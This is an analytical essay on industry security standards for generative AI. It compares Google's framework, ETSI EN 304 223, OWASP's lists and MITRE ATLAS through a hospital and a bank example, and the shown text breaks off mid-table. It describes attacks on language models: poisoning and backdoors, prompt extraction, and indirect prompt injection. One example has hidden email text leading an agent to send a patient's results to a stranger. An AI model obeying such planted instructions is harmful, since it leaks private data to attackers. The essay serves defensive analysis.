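# Industry security standards for generative AI, and what it takes for models to be secure by default

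## How generative AI systems are built and attacked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or actions in response to instructions, usually written in ordinary language. At its centre is a model, a large mathematical function that a company has fitted to a very large number of examples. Most organisations connect the model to other software, their own data and tools such as email, and together these form a generative AI system. An attacker can reach the system through any of these parts, and different organisations are often in charge of different parts.

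In June 2023 Google launched its Secure AI Framework, six elements of good practice for protecting AI systems, in a blog post. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) attributes the post to the cybersecurity executives Royal Hansen and Phil Venables. They wrote that there need to be "clear industry security standards for building and deploying this technology", and that a framework across the public and private sectors is essential so that "when AI models are implemented, they're secure-by-default". Google has kept both claims on its later page about the framework.

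One set of security requirements can fit organisations that do very different work only if they face enough of the same dangers, which is not self-evident. It is also not self-evident that a model can come secure by default, because much of what an attacker can do depends on what the buyer connects to it.

### One model, two customers

A hospital might deploy an assistant that reads incoming email, looks up patient records and sends replies, while a bank buys the same underlying model for customer service, where it answers questions that account holders type into a chat window. Both systems use identical model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, but almost everything around the weights differs.

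ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, names the parties involved. A developer creates or adapts a model or an AI system. A system operator, or operator, deploys and maintains it in its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls permissions for the data the system needs, and an end-user is the employee or consumer who uses the system. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, AI News noted that a financial firm is both developer and operator if it fine-tunes an openly available model (trains it further on its own examples) to detect fraud. The hospital is arguably both as well, since connecting a model to a mailbox and a records database creates an AI system.

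An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as give answers. Sometimes nobody acts as its operator. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on unauthorised agents in health care. If nobody approved an agent, presumably nobody decided which records it may open.

### From training data to weights

Developers begin by collecting text. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that software splits text into), according to an estimate cited in the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Developers therefore gather pages from across the web, often from a published list of addresses, and no single body controls all the sites on the list. Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model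 learns behaviour they have chosen. For example, an attacker can buy a lapsed web domain that is still on the list and fill it with new content before the developer downloads it. The planted examples can give the model a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears.

It is hard to know how much developers should worry about data poisoning. According to NIST, an attacker may need to poison only a fairly small share of the training data, but must first gain some control over the training process, which makes such attacks difficult to mount in the real world. The documented cases NIST lists are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning after release from data that strangers sent them. A hospital's assistant would be similarly exposed if it were retrained every month on its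 own mailbox.

Training on the collected text produces a first set of weights. Further training on example answers and human ratings steers the model towards useful and acceptable responses. The developer then either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them private and sells access over the internet.

Private weights are worth stealing because anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief can break into the developer's servers and copy the file, or send the model carefully chosen queries and calculate some of the weights from the replies. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, describes one in which researchers recovered a single layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. The method needed the probabilities that the service returned with its text, and companies later restricted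 that feature. Theft of the whole file would be far more serious than the recovery of one layer, which is not enough to run the model, and it would harm the developer's customers too. Attackers who have the weights can remove the model's refusals by training it further, or take as long as they need to find inputs that defeat it and then use them against customers such as hospitals and banks.

Developers and operators also build on other people's parts, such as ready-made models, datasets and software libraries. An attacker who tampers with one of these components gains a way into every system that uses it. Some tampering adds ordinary malicious code. Zhou and colleagues report that a scan of Hugging Face, a public library of models, found 91 models and 9 dataset scripts that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. A backdoor inside the weights is harder to find. NIST warns that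 it can survive fine-tuning and safety training, and that a buyer may be unable to audit a model's weights the way programmers often audit open-source software.

### Hosting

Most organisations never hold the model's weights. The developer or a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, checks who is calling and bills for the tokens used, and the operator builds on the hosted model. Customers in finance and health care also commonly pay for a dedicated deployment in an environment they control or can audit, and they then take on some of the host's duties.

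Customers of a shared service, such as a hospital and a bank, may be using the same hardware without knowing it. To save computation, the serving software can store its work on the opening of one request and reuse it for later requests that open the same way, which makes those replies faster. If the stored work is shared across customers, one customer can test guesses about another's prompts by timing replies. Researchers cited by Zhou and colleagues checked 17 commercial services in the second half of 2024 and detected such reuse at eight, seven of which shared the stored work across customers.

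Abuse of paid capacity means feeding a system inputs that cause very long processing at someone else's expense. The extra processing alone does damage because the bill depends on the number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid irrelevant puzzles in documents that a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, would later retrieve. The answers stayed the same, but on one set of questions the model took up to 46 times as long. A hospital attacked this way would still send out correct replies, but they would be slow and the hospital would receive a large bill.

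The host and any reseller in between can be adversaries too, since the customer can do little to check what they supply. In mid-2024 an audit of nine hosting companies compared their versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and 11 of the 31 versions gave a different pattern of output. A difference does not necessarily mean fraud, but if a bank tested one version and received another, its tests would not have covered the model it was using.

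### What the operator adds

The operator usually writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places ahead of every request. A hospital's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about appointments and never to disclose one patient's details to another. System prompts are not a safe place for secrets, because attackers can extract them. NIST reports that researchers used a small set of fixed queries, including a simple request to repeat the conversation, to extract more than 60 per cent of the prompts they targeted in certain models.

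Retrieved documents come next. When an email arrives, the hospital's software searches the patient records and copies the relevant passages into the text that the model receives. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from information that was never in its training data, but it also gives an attacker new information to extract. The hospital controls this step as both the operator and the custodian of the data.

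Data extraction works by prompting a model until it reproduces confidential text, which can come from its training data or from the material in its current context. Models memorise some of their training data word for word, and one attack made ChatGPT emit such passages at about 150 times the normal rate. To extract text from the context, an attacker may only have to ask. This is the more immediate danger for the hospital, because every lookup puts a patient's record in the model's context. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's records would add the risk that it memorises them. Zhou and colleagues judge that fine-tuning datasets, which tend to be small and repetitive, are at greater risk of leaking than the original training data.

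The last parts of the system are the tools and the output. The bank's chat window shows the model's text to a customer, who can decide whether to believe it. The hospital's software treats some of the model's text as commands to open a record or send a message, and it may carry them out with no one watching. This kind of agent runs in a loop where the result of each action becomes part of the text for the next step, so one bad input can affect everything that follows.

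Users control little beyond what they ask and how far they trust the reply. The people who write to the hospital have no contract with the developer and no account on the system, but their words go straight into the model.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text it reads, such as an email, as an instruction. It is possible because software joins the system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved records and the incoming email into one sequence of tokens before the model produces anything. The software can label each part, but the labels are tokens too. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or address. Zhou and colleagues describe a privilege boundary between the operator's instructions, the user's input and third-party content, which nothing in current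 models enforces.

A prompt injection attack is direct when the user carries it out. For example, a bank customer might tell the bank's assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and reveal them. In an indirect attack, a third party plants the instruction in material that the system will later process, and the victim is often the user.

Any message the hospital receives could carry an indirect prompt injection. Suppose someone writes to ask about visiting hours and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up a named patient and include the latest test results in the reply. The software pastes the whole message into the model's input. The model can use the records and email tools because its job requires both, so if it follows the hidden instruction, it emails the results to the sender. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and each tool works as intended.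 Researchers have shown similar attacks. NIST describes an injected message that could make a model in an email program forward certain emails to an attacker's inbox, and another that would make the model send copies of the message to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading it as a worm.

Those were demonstrations, but criminals have since taken up the idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions, written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Two months earlier, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for use against agents. Neither report establishes how often the attempts succeed, but together they show that injection is not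 only a laboratory problem. Existing defences reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Standards bodies have shifted their attention in response, and in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy that concentrates on attacks on agents and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where NIST previously used "AI".

The bank uses the same model weights but faces much less risk from hidden instructions, as long as its assistant reads only what customers type and has no tools. Once the bank lets the assistant open attachments or move money, its risk becomes much more like the hospital's.

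### Security and safety

Poisoning, theft, extraction and injection are security problems because they all require an attacker. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define security as a system's resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and safety as its capacity to avoid unintended harm, including when nobody is attacking it. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental damage. It doesn't help against someone who alters the message deliberately, because that person can compute a matching checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

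The hospital's assistant could tell a patient to double a dose because it misread the record, which is a safety failure, or because an email contained an instruction to do so, which begins as a security failure. The harm to the patient is the same, but the hospital needs to distinguish the two to choose a remedy. Testing on ordinary cases may uncover the misreading. To guard against the emailed instruction, the hospital has to limit what text from strangers can make the assistant do.

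Conversely, attackers can exploit a model's ordinary weaknesses, such as accepting input without checking it. Work on one side can also set back the other. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps engineers find its faults but may also help attackers find them, and that aggressive training against attacks can make a model less accurate on harmless inputs.

Sources differ on what counts as safety and what counts as security. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 treats malicious use as a safety problem, whereas Lin and colleagues class a user deliberately tricking a model out of its restrictions as a security problem. Hansen and Venables wrote broadly of deploying AI "in a responsible manner", but the risks they named in Google's post all involve an adversary: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection and extraction of confidential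 information from that data. Standards written to meet those four risks would leave errors that involve no adversary, such as the misread dose, to other rules.

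## What counts as a security standard

Hansen and Venables called for industry security standards in the same post in which they launched a framework. The two are easy to confuse, and a company that "follows" a framework may seem to have met a standard. With a standard, an outsider who has no reason to take the company's word, such as an auditor, regulator, customer or court, could show that the company had failed to meet it. To do that, the outsider needs a requirement specific enough to violate and evidence of what the company did.

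### Six kinds of document

One obvious safeguard for the hospital's assistant is a log of what it does. Some kinds of document commit the hospital to keeping that log more firmly than others.

A framework organises risks and good practice but does not define what would count as failing to meet it. For example, it might recommend that a hospital monitor its AI systems for anomalies. If a manager glances at a dashboard once a month, the hospital has done some monitoring, and nobody can prove that it was too little.

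A threat list describes what attackers do or what tends to go wrong, but it sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet. For example, an entry on instructions hidden in emails gives the hospital a good reason to keep a log but doesn't require it to.

A control catalogue is a collection of specific safeguards, or controls, such as requiring a login or recording every action. An outsider can check whether a well-written control is in place. But most catalogues are lists to choose from, so until someone decides which controls apply to a hospital, for example, a missing control doesn't show that the hospital has fallen short.

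A security standard is an agreed document that states who has to do what, in terms an outsider can check. A standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, requires operators to log system and user actions, so a hospital that claims to meet it but keeps no log is making a false claim. Most standards are voluntary, so a hospital that never claimed to meet one hasn't breached it.

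A certificate is a statement, usually from an independent body, that somebody checked a company or product against a standard on a certain date. It can't be more demanding than the standard behind it. It can also cover less than it appears to. For example, a hospital's certificate might cover its payroll software but not its AI assistant.

A law binds an organization whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court decides whether the organization broke it. Lawmakers often use broad terms and leave the detail to standards, so whether an organization broke the law can depend on a standard it was formally free to ignore.

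### Google's framework

Google calls the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) "a conceptual framework for secure AI systems". Its six elements cover most of a security team's work.

| Element | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem | Apply existing protections to AI, build up staff expertise, and adapt known defences to new attacks such as prompt injection | Which protections count as foundations, and how many attacks may still get through |
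| 2. Extend detection and response | Monitor what goes into and comes out of generative AI systems, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate them | What to record, how long to keep it and how quickly to respond |
| 3. Automate defences | Use AI to respond to incidents faster and on a larger scale | Which decisions still need a person |
| 4. Harmonise platform-level controls | Give every AI application in the organisation the same protections, built into its platforms and development process | Which controls, and who may grant an exception |
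| 5. Adapt controls | Test constantly, learn from incidents and user feedback, and retrain or adjust models in response to attacks | How often to test, who does it, and what result should stop a launch |
| 6. Contextualise AI risks in surrounding business processes | Assess the risk of the whole process that the AI is part of, including where its data came from, and automate checks on its performance | How much risk is acceptable |

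Google sets no minimum, deadline or pass mark for any of the six elements. Under the fifth, it suggests that organisations can hold red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The bank might hire specialists for a month before each release, while the hospital might ask someone in the IT department to try a few hostile emails. Both could say they had followed Google's advice, and an outsider who thought the hospital had done a poor job could not point to a requirement it had missed.

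A pass mark would have been especially useful for SAIF's first element. Google suggests adapting defences against SQL injection, such as cleaning and limiting inputs, to prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection reliably because a database lets them send the command and the data separately. Current models offer no such separation, so these defences are weaker against prompt injection, and SAIF does not specify how much weaker.

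Two of Google's security staff, Chuvakin and Stone, argue for this looseness in a later paper, *SAIF in the real world*. They imagine three assistants built on language models: one answers new employees' questions inside a company, one is a public chatbot, and one cancels orders and buys replacements for customers. All three are open to prompt injection, but the danger is greater for the public chatbot than for the internal assistant, and greatest for the agent, which can spend money. A rule strict enough for the agent would waste effort on the internal assistant. Chuvakin and Stone also warn security teams against fixating on a new threat without asking what it could do in the intended use.

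Chuvakin and Stone call SAIF an "umbrella framework", meaning that more detailed documents fit under its elements. Their paper adds questions for each stage of a model's life, such as whether the system will face the public, where the model will run and whether the organisation has permission to use its data for this purpose. Working through these questions would probably help a hospital build a safer assistant, but the hospital could answer "we don't know" to all of them without failing SAIF.

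Google also uses "secure-by-default" twice in describing the elements, without defining it. Both times, the term refers to protections in the infrastructure and platforms around a model, including Google's own, and not to how the model behaves when a customer first switches it on.

### Lists of threats and lists of controls

The best-known threat list comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that has ranked the risks of web applications since 2003. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that produces text). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which the outlet produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order:

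1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, which includes running up the victim's bill
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as the leak of a system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the numerical index that software searches to find relevant documents
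10. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's text to other software without checking it

The ranking combines practitioners' votes with records of several thousand incidents, and the two can differ sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the danger. The evidence for sensitive information disclosure is firmer because the votes match the incident records. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, which fits the spread of agents like the hospital's.

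Misinformation can occur without an attacker, and under Lin and colleagues' definition it is mostly a safety problem. OWASP's list includes it, so a company that used that list to set the scope of its security work would cover errors such as a misread dose, which Google's four risks leave out.

Nobody can fail OWASP's Top 10 for language models, and OWASP has more or less said the same about its older list for web applications. It calls the older list an awareness document but notes that organisations have treated it as a standard from the beginning. OWASP explains that the list describes risks, some of which no test can settle, and discourages anyone from claiming to cover the whole list because the claim would be untrue. The list for language models has the same limitation. To prove excessive agency, for example, an outsider would first have to establish how much agency the hospital's assistant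 needed, and the Top 10 offers no way to decide that.

OWASP has a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, for companies that want something testable. OWASP describes it as a catalogue, despite the title. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data to monitoring. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, Level 2 for systems that handle personal data or face customers, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets. The hospital fits both Level 2 and Level 3 and would have to choose. Once the hospital has declared a version and a level, an outsider can show if it missed a requirement.

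Even a testable requirement may be weak. Under one entry in the chapter on agents, the assessor must verify "that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", meaning that the hospital regularly replaces the keys its assistant uses to prove its identity to other software. An auditor could ask for the schedule and the record of replacements, but the hospital would apparently still pass if it replaced the keys only once every ten years.

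MITRE ATLAS describes attacks in more detail than OWASP does. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government, and ATLAS is its public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE arranges it by tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. According to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), in August it held 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. An attacker could combine several techniques against the hospital, first searching its website for details of the assistant, then injecting a prompt by email, then extracting data through the model's reply.

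*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has added a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. Companies that took part in this work include HCA Healthcare, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group. Monthly updates suit a threat list because new attacks can appear at any time. They would be awkward in a standard, since a company that passed in March might fail in April without having changed anything.

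MITRE describes the mitigations in ATLAS as security concepts and classes of technology, so they are not requirements either. According to EC-Council, the ATLAS mitigations for prompt injection are guardrails (rules or filters that limit what a model may produce), guidelines for the model and a record of its activity. MITRE doesn't state how good a guardrail has to be. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on scripts that let a defender rehearse an attack, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. An outsider could use such a script to repeat the hospital's test and compare results, but somebody else would have to decide which result was good enough.

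### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI adopted its baseline standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard draws on the kinds of document described so far. Alongside its principles, it cites Google's guide to SAIF, the mitigations in ATLAS, and the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP resource. It lists them all as informative references, so a company can meet the standard without reading them.

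EN 304 223 covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. It has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, nearly all of which name the parties they apply to. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company has to meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. The rules forbid "must" except in quotations. Counting every numbered provision and sub-provision gives the following totals.

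| Phase | Principles | Provisions | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness of threats, design for security, risk management, human responsibility | 26 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
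| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one requirement, which makes it a different kind of document from SAIF. The requirements are thinnest in maintenance, the phase in which the hospital runs its assistant. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a hospital that never looked at its logs could still conform.

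Several other recommendations cover things an outsider would very much want. Developers must test a model before releasing it, but the standard only recommends that developers and operators use independent testers and that developers share their findings with operators. It also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. The hospital must carry out due diligence when it chooses an outside provider, but the standard only recommends making sure that the provider follows EN 304 223, so the hospital can meet the standard even if its provider doesn't.

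A provision can use the word "shall" and still be too vague to check. ETSI says that developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't state which attacks or how often the system has to withstand them. Under a strict reading, no generative AI system meets this requirement, because no existing defence stops every prompt injection. ETSI itself notes, under another principle, that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after a company has applied its controls. Under a loose reading, any system with some defences would pass. The requirement to put "proportionate" protections around confidential model weights is also hard to check, because a developer and an auditor can disagree indefinitely about what is proportionate.

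ETSI handles unsolved problems better where it requires disclosure. A developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve must tell operators, who must tell end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat. An auditor can't measure whether the hospital's assistant is immune to hidden instructions, but can ask for the warnings that the developer sent to the hospital and that the hospital gave its staff.

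The named roles help an outsider work out whom to ask. The hospital is operator, developer and data custodian, so it has the duties of all three, while the supplier of the model has a developer's duties for the model itself. ETSI also defines "affected entities", which presumably should include people such as those who write to the hospital. But the definition covers individuals "not directly affected by AI systems", which looks like a drafting error. One provision requires end-users, as well as companies, to protect sensitive data. An auditor could check this for the hospital's staff, but could hardly do so for the bank's customers at home.

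### Evidence for three requirements

ETSI gives guidance on assessing conformance in a companion document, TS 104 216, but the wording of the standard's provisions is enough to work out roughly what the hospital or its supplier would have to show.

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to make sure that an AI system that interacts with other systems or data has only the permissions it needs for its function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The hospital would show an auditor a list of everything the assistant's account can do in the mailbox and the records database, with a reason for each permission and a dated risk assessment. The auditor could then log in with a copy of the account and try to delete a record. If the deletion worked and the assistant's job did not involve deleting records, the hospital would have failed to meet the provision.

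However, the hospital decides how to describe the assistant's function. If it describes the function as answering any question about any patient, access to every record is "required". Even with a narrow description, an instruction hidden in an email can make the assistant misuse permissions it needs, so the hospital could fully meet this provision and still send a patient's test results to a stranger.

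Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is much easier to check. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The supplier would show a published list of files, versions and hashes, and the hospital would compute the hash of the file it downloaded and compare it with the one listed. A missing list is an obvious failure, and anyone with the file can find a wrong hash in minutes.

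A matching hash shows that the hospital has the file its supplier published. If the supplier's training data contained a backdoor, the backdoored file still matches. The hospital also has to get the list from somewhere an attacker can't alter, since someone able to replace both the file and the list could make them match. A customer that uses the model over the internet receives no file, so it has nothing to compare.

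Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. An evaluation is a set of tests with recorded results. To comply, the hospital would produce a report that names the exact version of the model, the tests, the results and the date, and its supplier would do the same for any model the supplier built on. A report dated after the launch or about a different version would show a failure to comply.

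ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to re-run or what score to reach. The hospital could conform by repeating a published test of medical knowledge and filing the result, without sending its assistant a hostile email. A separate provision requires operators to test the whole system before deployment, but it doesn't name any attacks either. An outsider can therefore show much more easily that the hospital didn't test its assistant than that it tested it badly.

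### Default settings

The word "default" does not appear in EN 304 223, and none of its 72 provisions specifies the state in which a supplier must deliver a system. The standard therefore has no direct counterpart to Google's second claim, that models should be secure by default when organisations put them to use.

Some provisions come close. The rule on permissions limits what the assistant may do, whoever chose the settings. A company that adds or changes a setting shall include the resulting risks in its threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Developers shall manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need. ETSI gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. Operators shall also give end-users guidance on configuration.

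None of this covers what happens if the hospital leaves the default settings unchanged. Suppose a supplier sells an assistant with automatic replies switched on. The supplier has assessed and documented the risk, and explained on page 40 of the manual how to switch the replies off. If automatic replies are part of the advertised function, the supplier seems to have met every relevant requirement. But a hospital that never reads that page will run the riskier version. A standard that covered defaults would have to require the supplier to deliver the assistant with automatic replies off. An outsider could check this by looking at the settings on delivery.

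### What seven groups of rules cover

EN 304 223 is one of many documents a company might turn to. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks, standards and laws clause by clause. Their comparison does not include EN 304 223, but it covers OWASP's Top 10 (2025 edition), MITRE ATLAS, two guides from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), NIST's risk management framework with its supplement on generative AI, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, and China's rules for generative AI services together with a Chinese national standard.

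Zhou and colleagues checked each group against six goals for a hosted model. The provider should keep the model and the applications built on it confidential, and should protect users' data. The model should follow its provider's policies and respect the order of priority between the operator's instructions and everyone else's. The customer should get the model and the billing it agreed to. The service should remain available at a bounded cost even under attack, and people should be able to trace outputs and audit behaviour. They counted a goal as covered if a document lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the document addresses it only through general governance or a related category.

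Confidentiality and the model's behaviour get the most attention. OWASP and ATLAS both have specific entries for leaked data, extracted system prompts and prompt injection. The EU's AI Act also addresses such attacks, but Zhou and colleagues rate its coverage as partial because the relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Their ratings measure what a document mentions and are a poor guide to whether anyone can enforce it, so OWASP's list scores higher here than the AI Act, which regulators can enforce against companies.

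Coverage of availability and cost is more uneven. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list the abuse of paid capacity as a risk, but NIST's documents do not, and none of the 50 defences in Zhou and colleagues' review is aimed at it. OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests from one source. This is sensible against a flood of requests but would do little against the puzzles hidden in retrieved documents, because they make a single request expensive.

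The gap that all seven groups share concerns the deal between customer and provider. No document among them requires that a customer be able to verify which model processed a request or how much use the provider billed. Zhou and colleagues define what a customer is owed with two conditions, which should hold for every request x that the customer might send:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

c(x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M(x) gives the probability of each response the agreed model could produce for request x, and S(x) gives the same probabilities for the model the provider actually runs. D is an agreed measure of the distance between the two, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between machines. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model breaks this condition. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price per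 token and c(x) is the bill. If the price is $10 per million tokens and a request uses 2,000, the customer owes two cents. A provider that reports 3,000 tokens for that request charges three cents and breaks the second condition.

Both conditions are specific enough that a violation can be defined, which is half of the test for a standard. The other half, evidence that the conditions are being met, is missing. A customer can't tell from individual replies which model wrote them, and reasoning models make the bill even harder to check because the customer also pays for hidden tokens, which often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one.

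Customers can do limited checks of a hosted model themselves. In model equality testing, the customer collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. Using an average of about ten replies per prompt, the method detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it typically caught a change about three times in four. The 2024 audit of hosted Llama models was possible because Meta publishes the weights. With a private model, the customer can only compare current replies with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show whether the original model was the right one. Neither comparison checks whether the customer was billed correctly.

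Providers could supply better proof, but every method Zhou and colleagues found needs the provider's cooperation. One produces a mathematical proof that a particular model computed a particular reply. It works for models of up to 13 billion weights and takes up to 15 minutes per proof, which is far too slow for a bank's chat window. Another checks the count of hidden tokens, and it detected false counts or fabricated reasoning up to 94.7 per cent of the time.

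EN 304 223 has the same gap. Its requirement on hashes helps customers who receive a file, and it has no provision on billing. The closest it comes is to recommend that developers help operators cope with changes to a model, for example by letting them request a particular version by name. Operators must still trust the provider to serve that version. An auditor could confirm that the hospital re-ran its evaluations on the version it was promised, but the standard gives the auditor no way to confirm that the same version is now answering the hospital's email.

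## The argument for standards shared across sectors

ETSI's baseline applies to the hospital, the bank and almost everyone else who deploys an AI system. Even if an auditor could check every requirement in it, somebody would still have to explain why organisations that do such different work should share one document. The argument for sharing has five premises:

1. The same few models, software libraries and attacks recur in every sector.
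2. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is.
3. Much of the loss from a breach falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it.
4. Overlapping rules waste effort.
5. A standard would reduce losses and not only produce paperwork.

Security standards are justified because buyers can't easily see how secure a product is and because some losses fall on outsiders. These reasons would hold even if each sector wrote its own standards. The case for sharing them is that sectors face common attacks and would otherwise duplicate work. The whole argument depends largely on whether standards reduce losses.

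### Common attacks, different consequences

If a hospital and a bank use the same model weights, an input that defeats the model at one may well defeat it at the other. The same applies to a power utility whose assistant runs on those weights, reads maintenance reports and sensor data, and recommends settings to the control room. None of the ten risks on OWASP's list is specific to one industry, and a hospital company and two banks helped with MITRE's recent work on ATLAS.

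When organisations in several sectors use the same software, one weak default can put them all in breach of their rules at once. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI assistant to more than 24 chat services and more than 40 model providers. By default, OpenClaw opens a channel as soon as the user enters credentials for it, loads add-ons without checking who signed them, and keeps no proper audit trail. Metere finds that the missing audit trail conflicts with both HIPAA, the US law on health data, and SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and that sending regulated data to a cloud model whose provider may keep it conflicts with HIPAA and EU data protection law. The paper introduces a hardened version of OpenClaw, so Metere had a reason to stress the original's faults, but anyone can look up the rules.

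Several of the forty providers on Metere's list, such as Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and OpenRouter, host or resell models that other companies developed. The number of providers therefore overstates the number of models, and is less at odds with "the same few models" than it may seem.

The main objection is that the same attack has different consequences in different sectors. Suppose one hidden instruction works against all three assistants. The hospital sends a patient's test results to a stranger and can't take them back. The bank, if its assistant can move money, makes a payment it may be able to refund. The utility's operators act on a false recommendation and cut power to a district, which may include the hospital.

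Guidance for utilities reflects this. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies warn of two risks that have little relevance to a bank's chat window: an AI system's model of a physical process can become less accurate over time, and AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed.

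Supporters of shared standards reply that a common base can support sector overlays, which are sets of controls adapted from a general catalogue to one kind of system or sector. NIST already works in roughly this way. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that any organisation might want, and a "profile" prioritises them for a particular context. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use it. NIST is also writing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems.

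Banks have the most developed sector-specific standards. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes a profile from the Cyber Risk Institute that nearly 50 financial institutions use. In February 2026 the US Treasury added a risk management framework for AI in finance, which turns NIST's general AI risk framework into 230 control objectives. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* reports that the framework sorts these objectives by an institution's stage of AI adoption. More than 100 financial institutions took part in the work, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. The framework isn't binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects it to come up in examinations and contract negotiations.

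The table below sorts requirements into a base and three overlays, one each for a hospital, a bank and a utility. The base comes from ETSI's standard. The hospital's additions come from Metere's reading of health rules, the bank's from Metere and the Cyber Risk Institute, and the utility's from CISA.

| Who | Requirements |
|---|---|
| All three | Check where models and add-ons came from; give the AI system only the access its task needs; log what it does; test it before use; tell users about known risks |
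| Hospital adds | Contracts that bind any outside company handling patient data; labels that keep patient data from people without clearance to see it |
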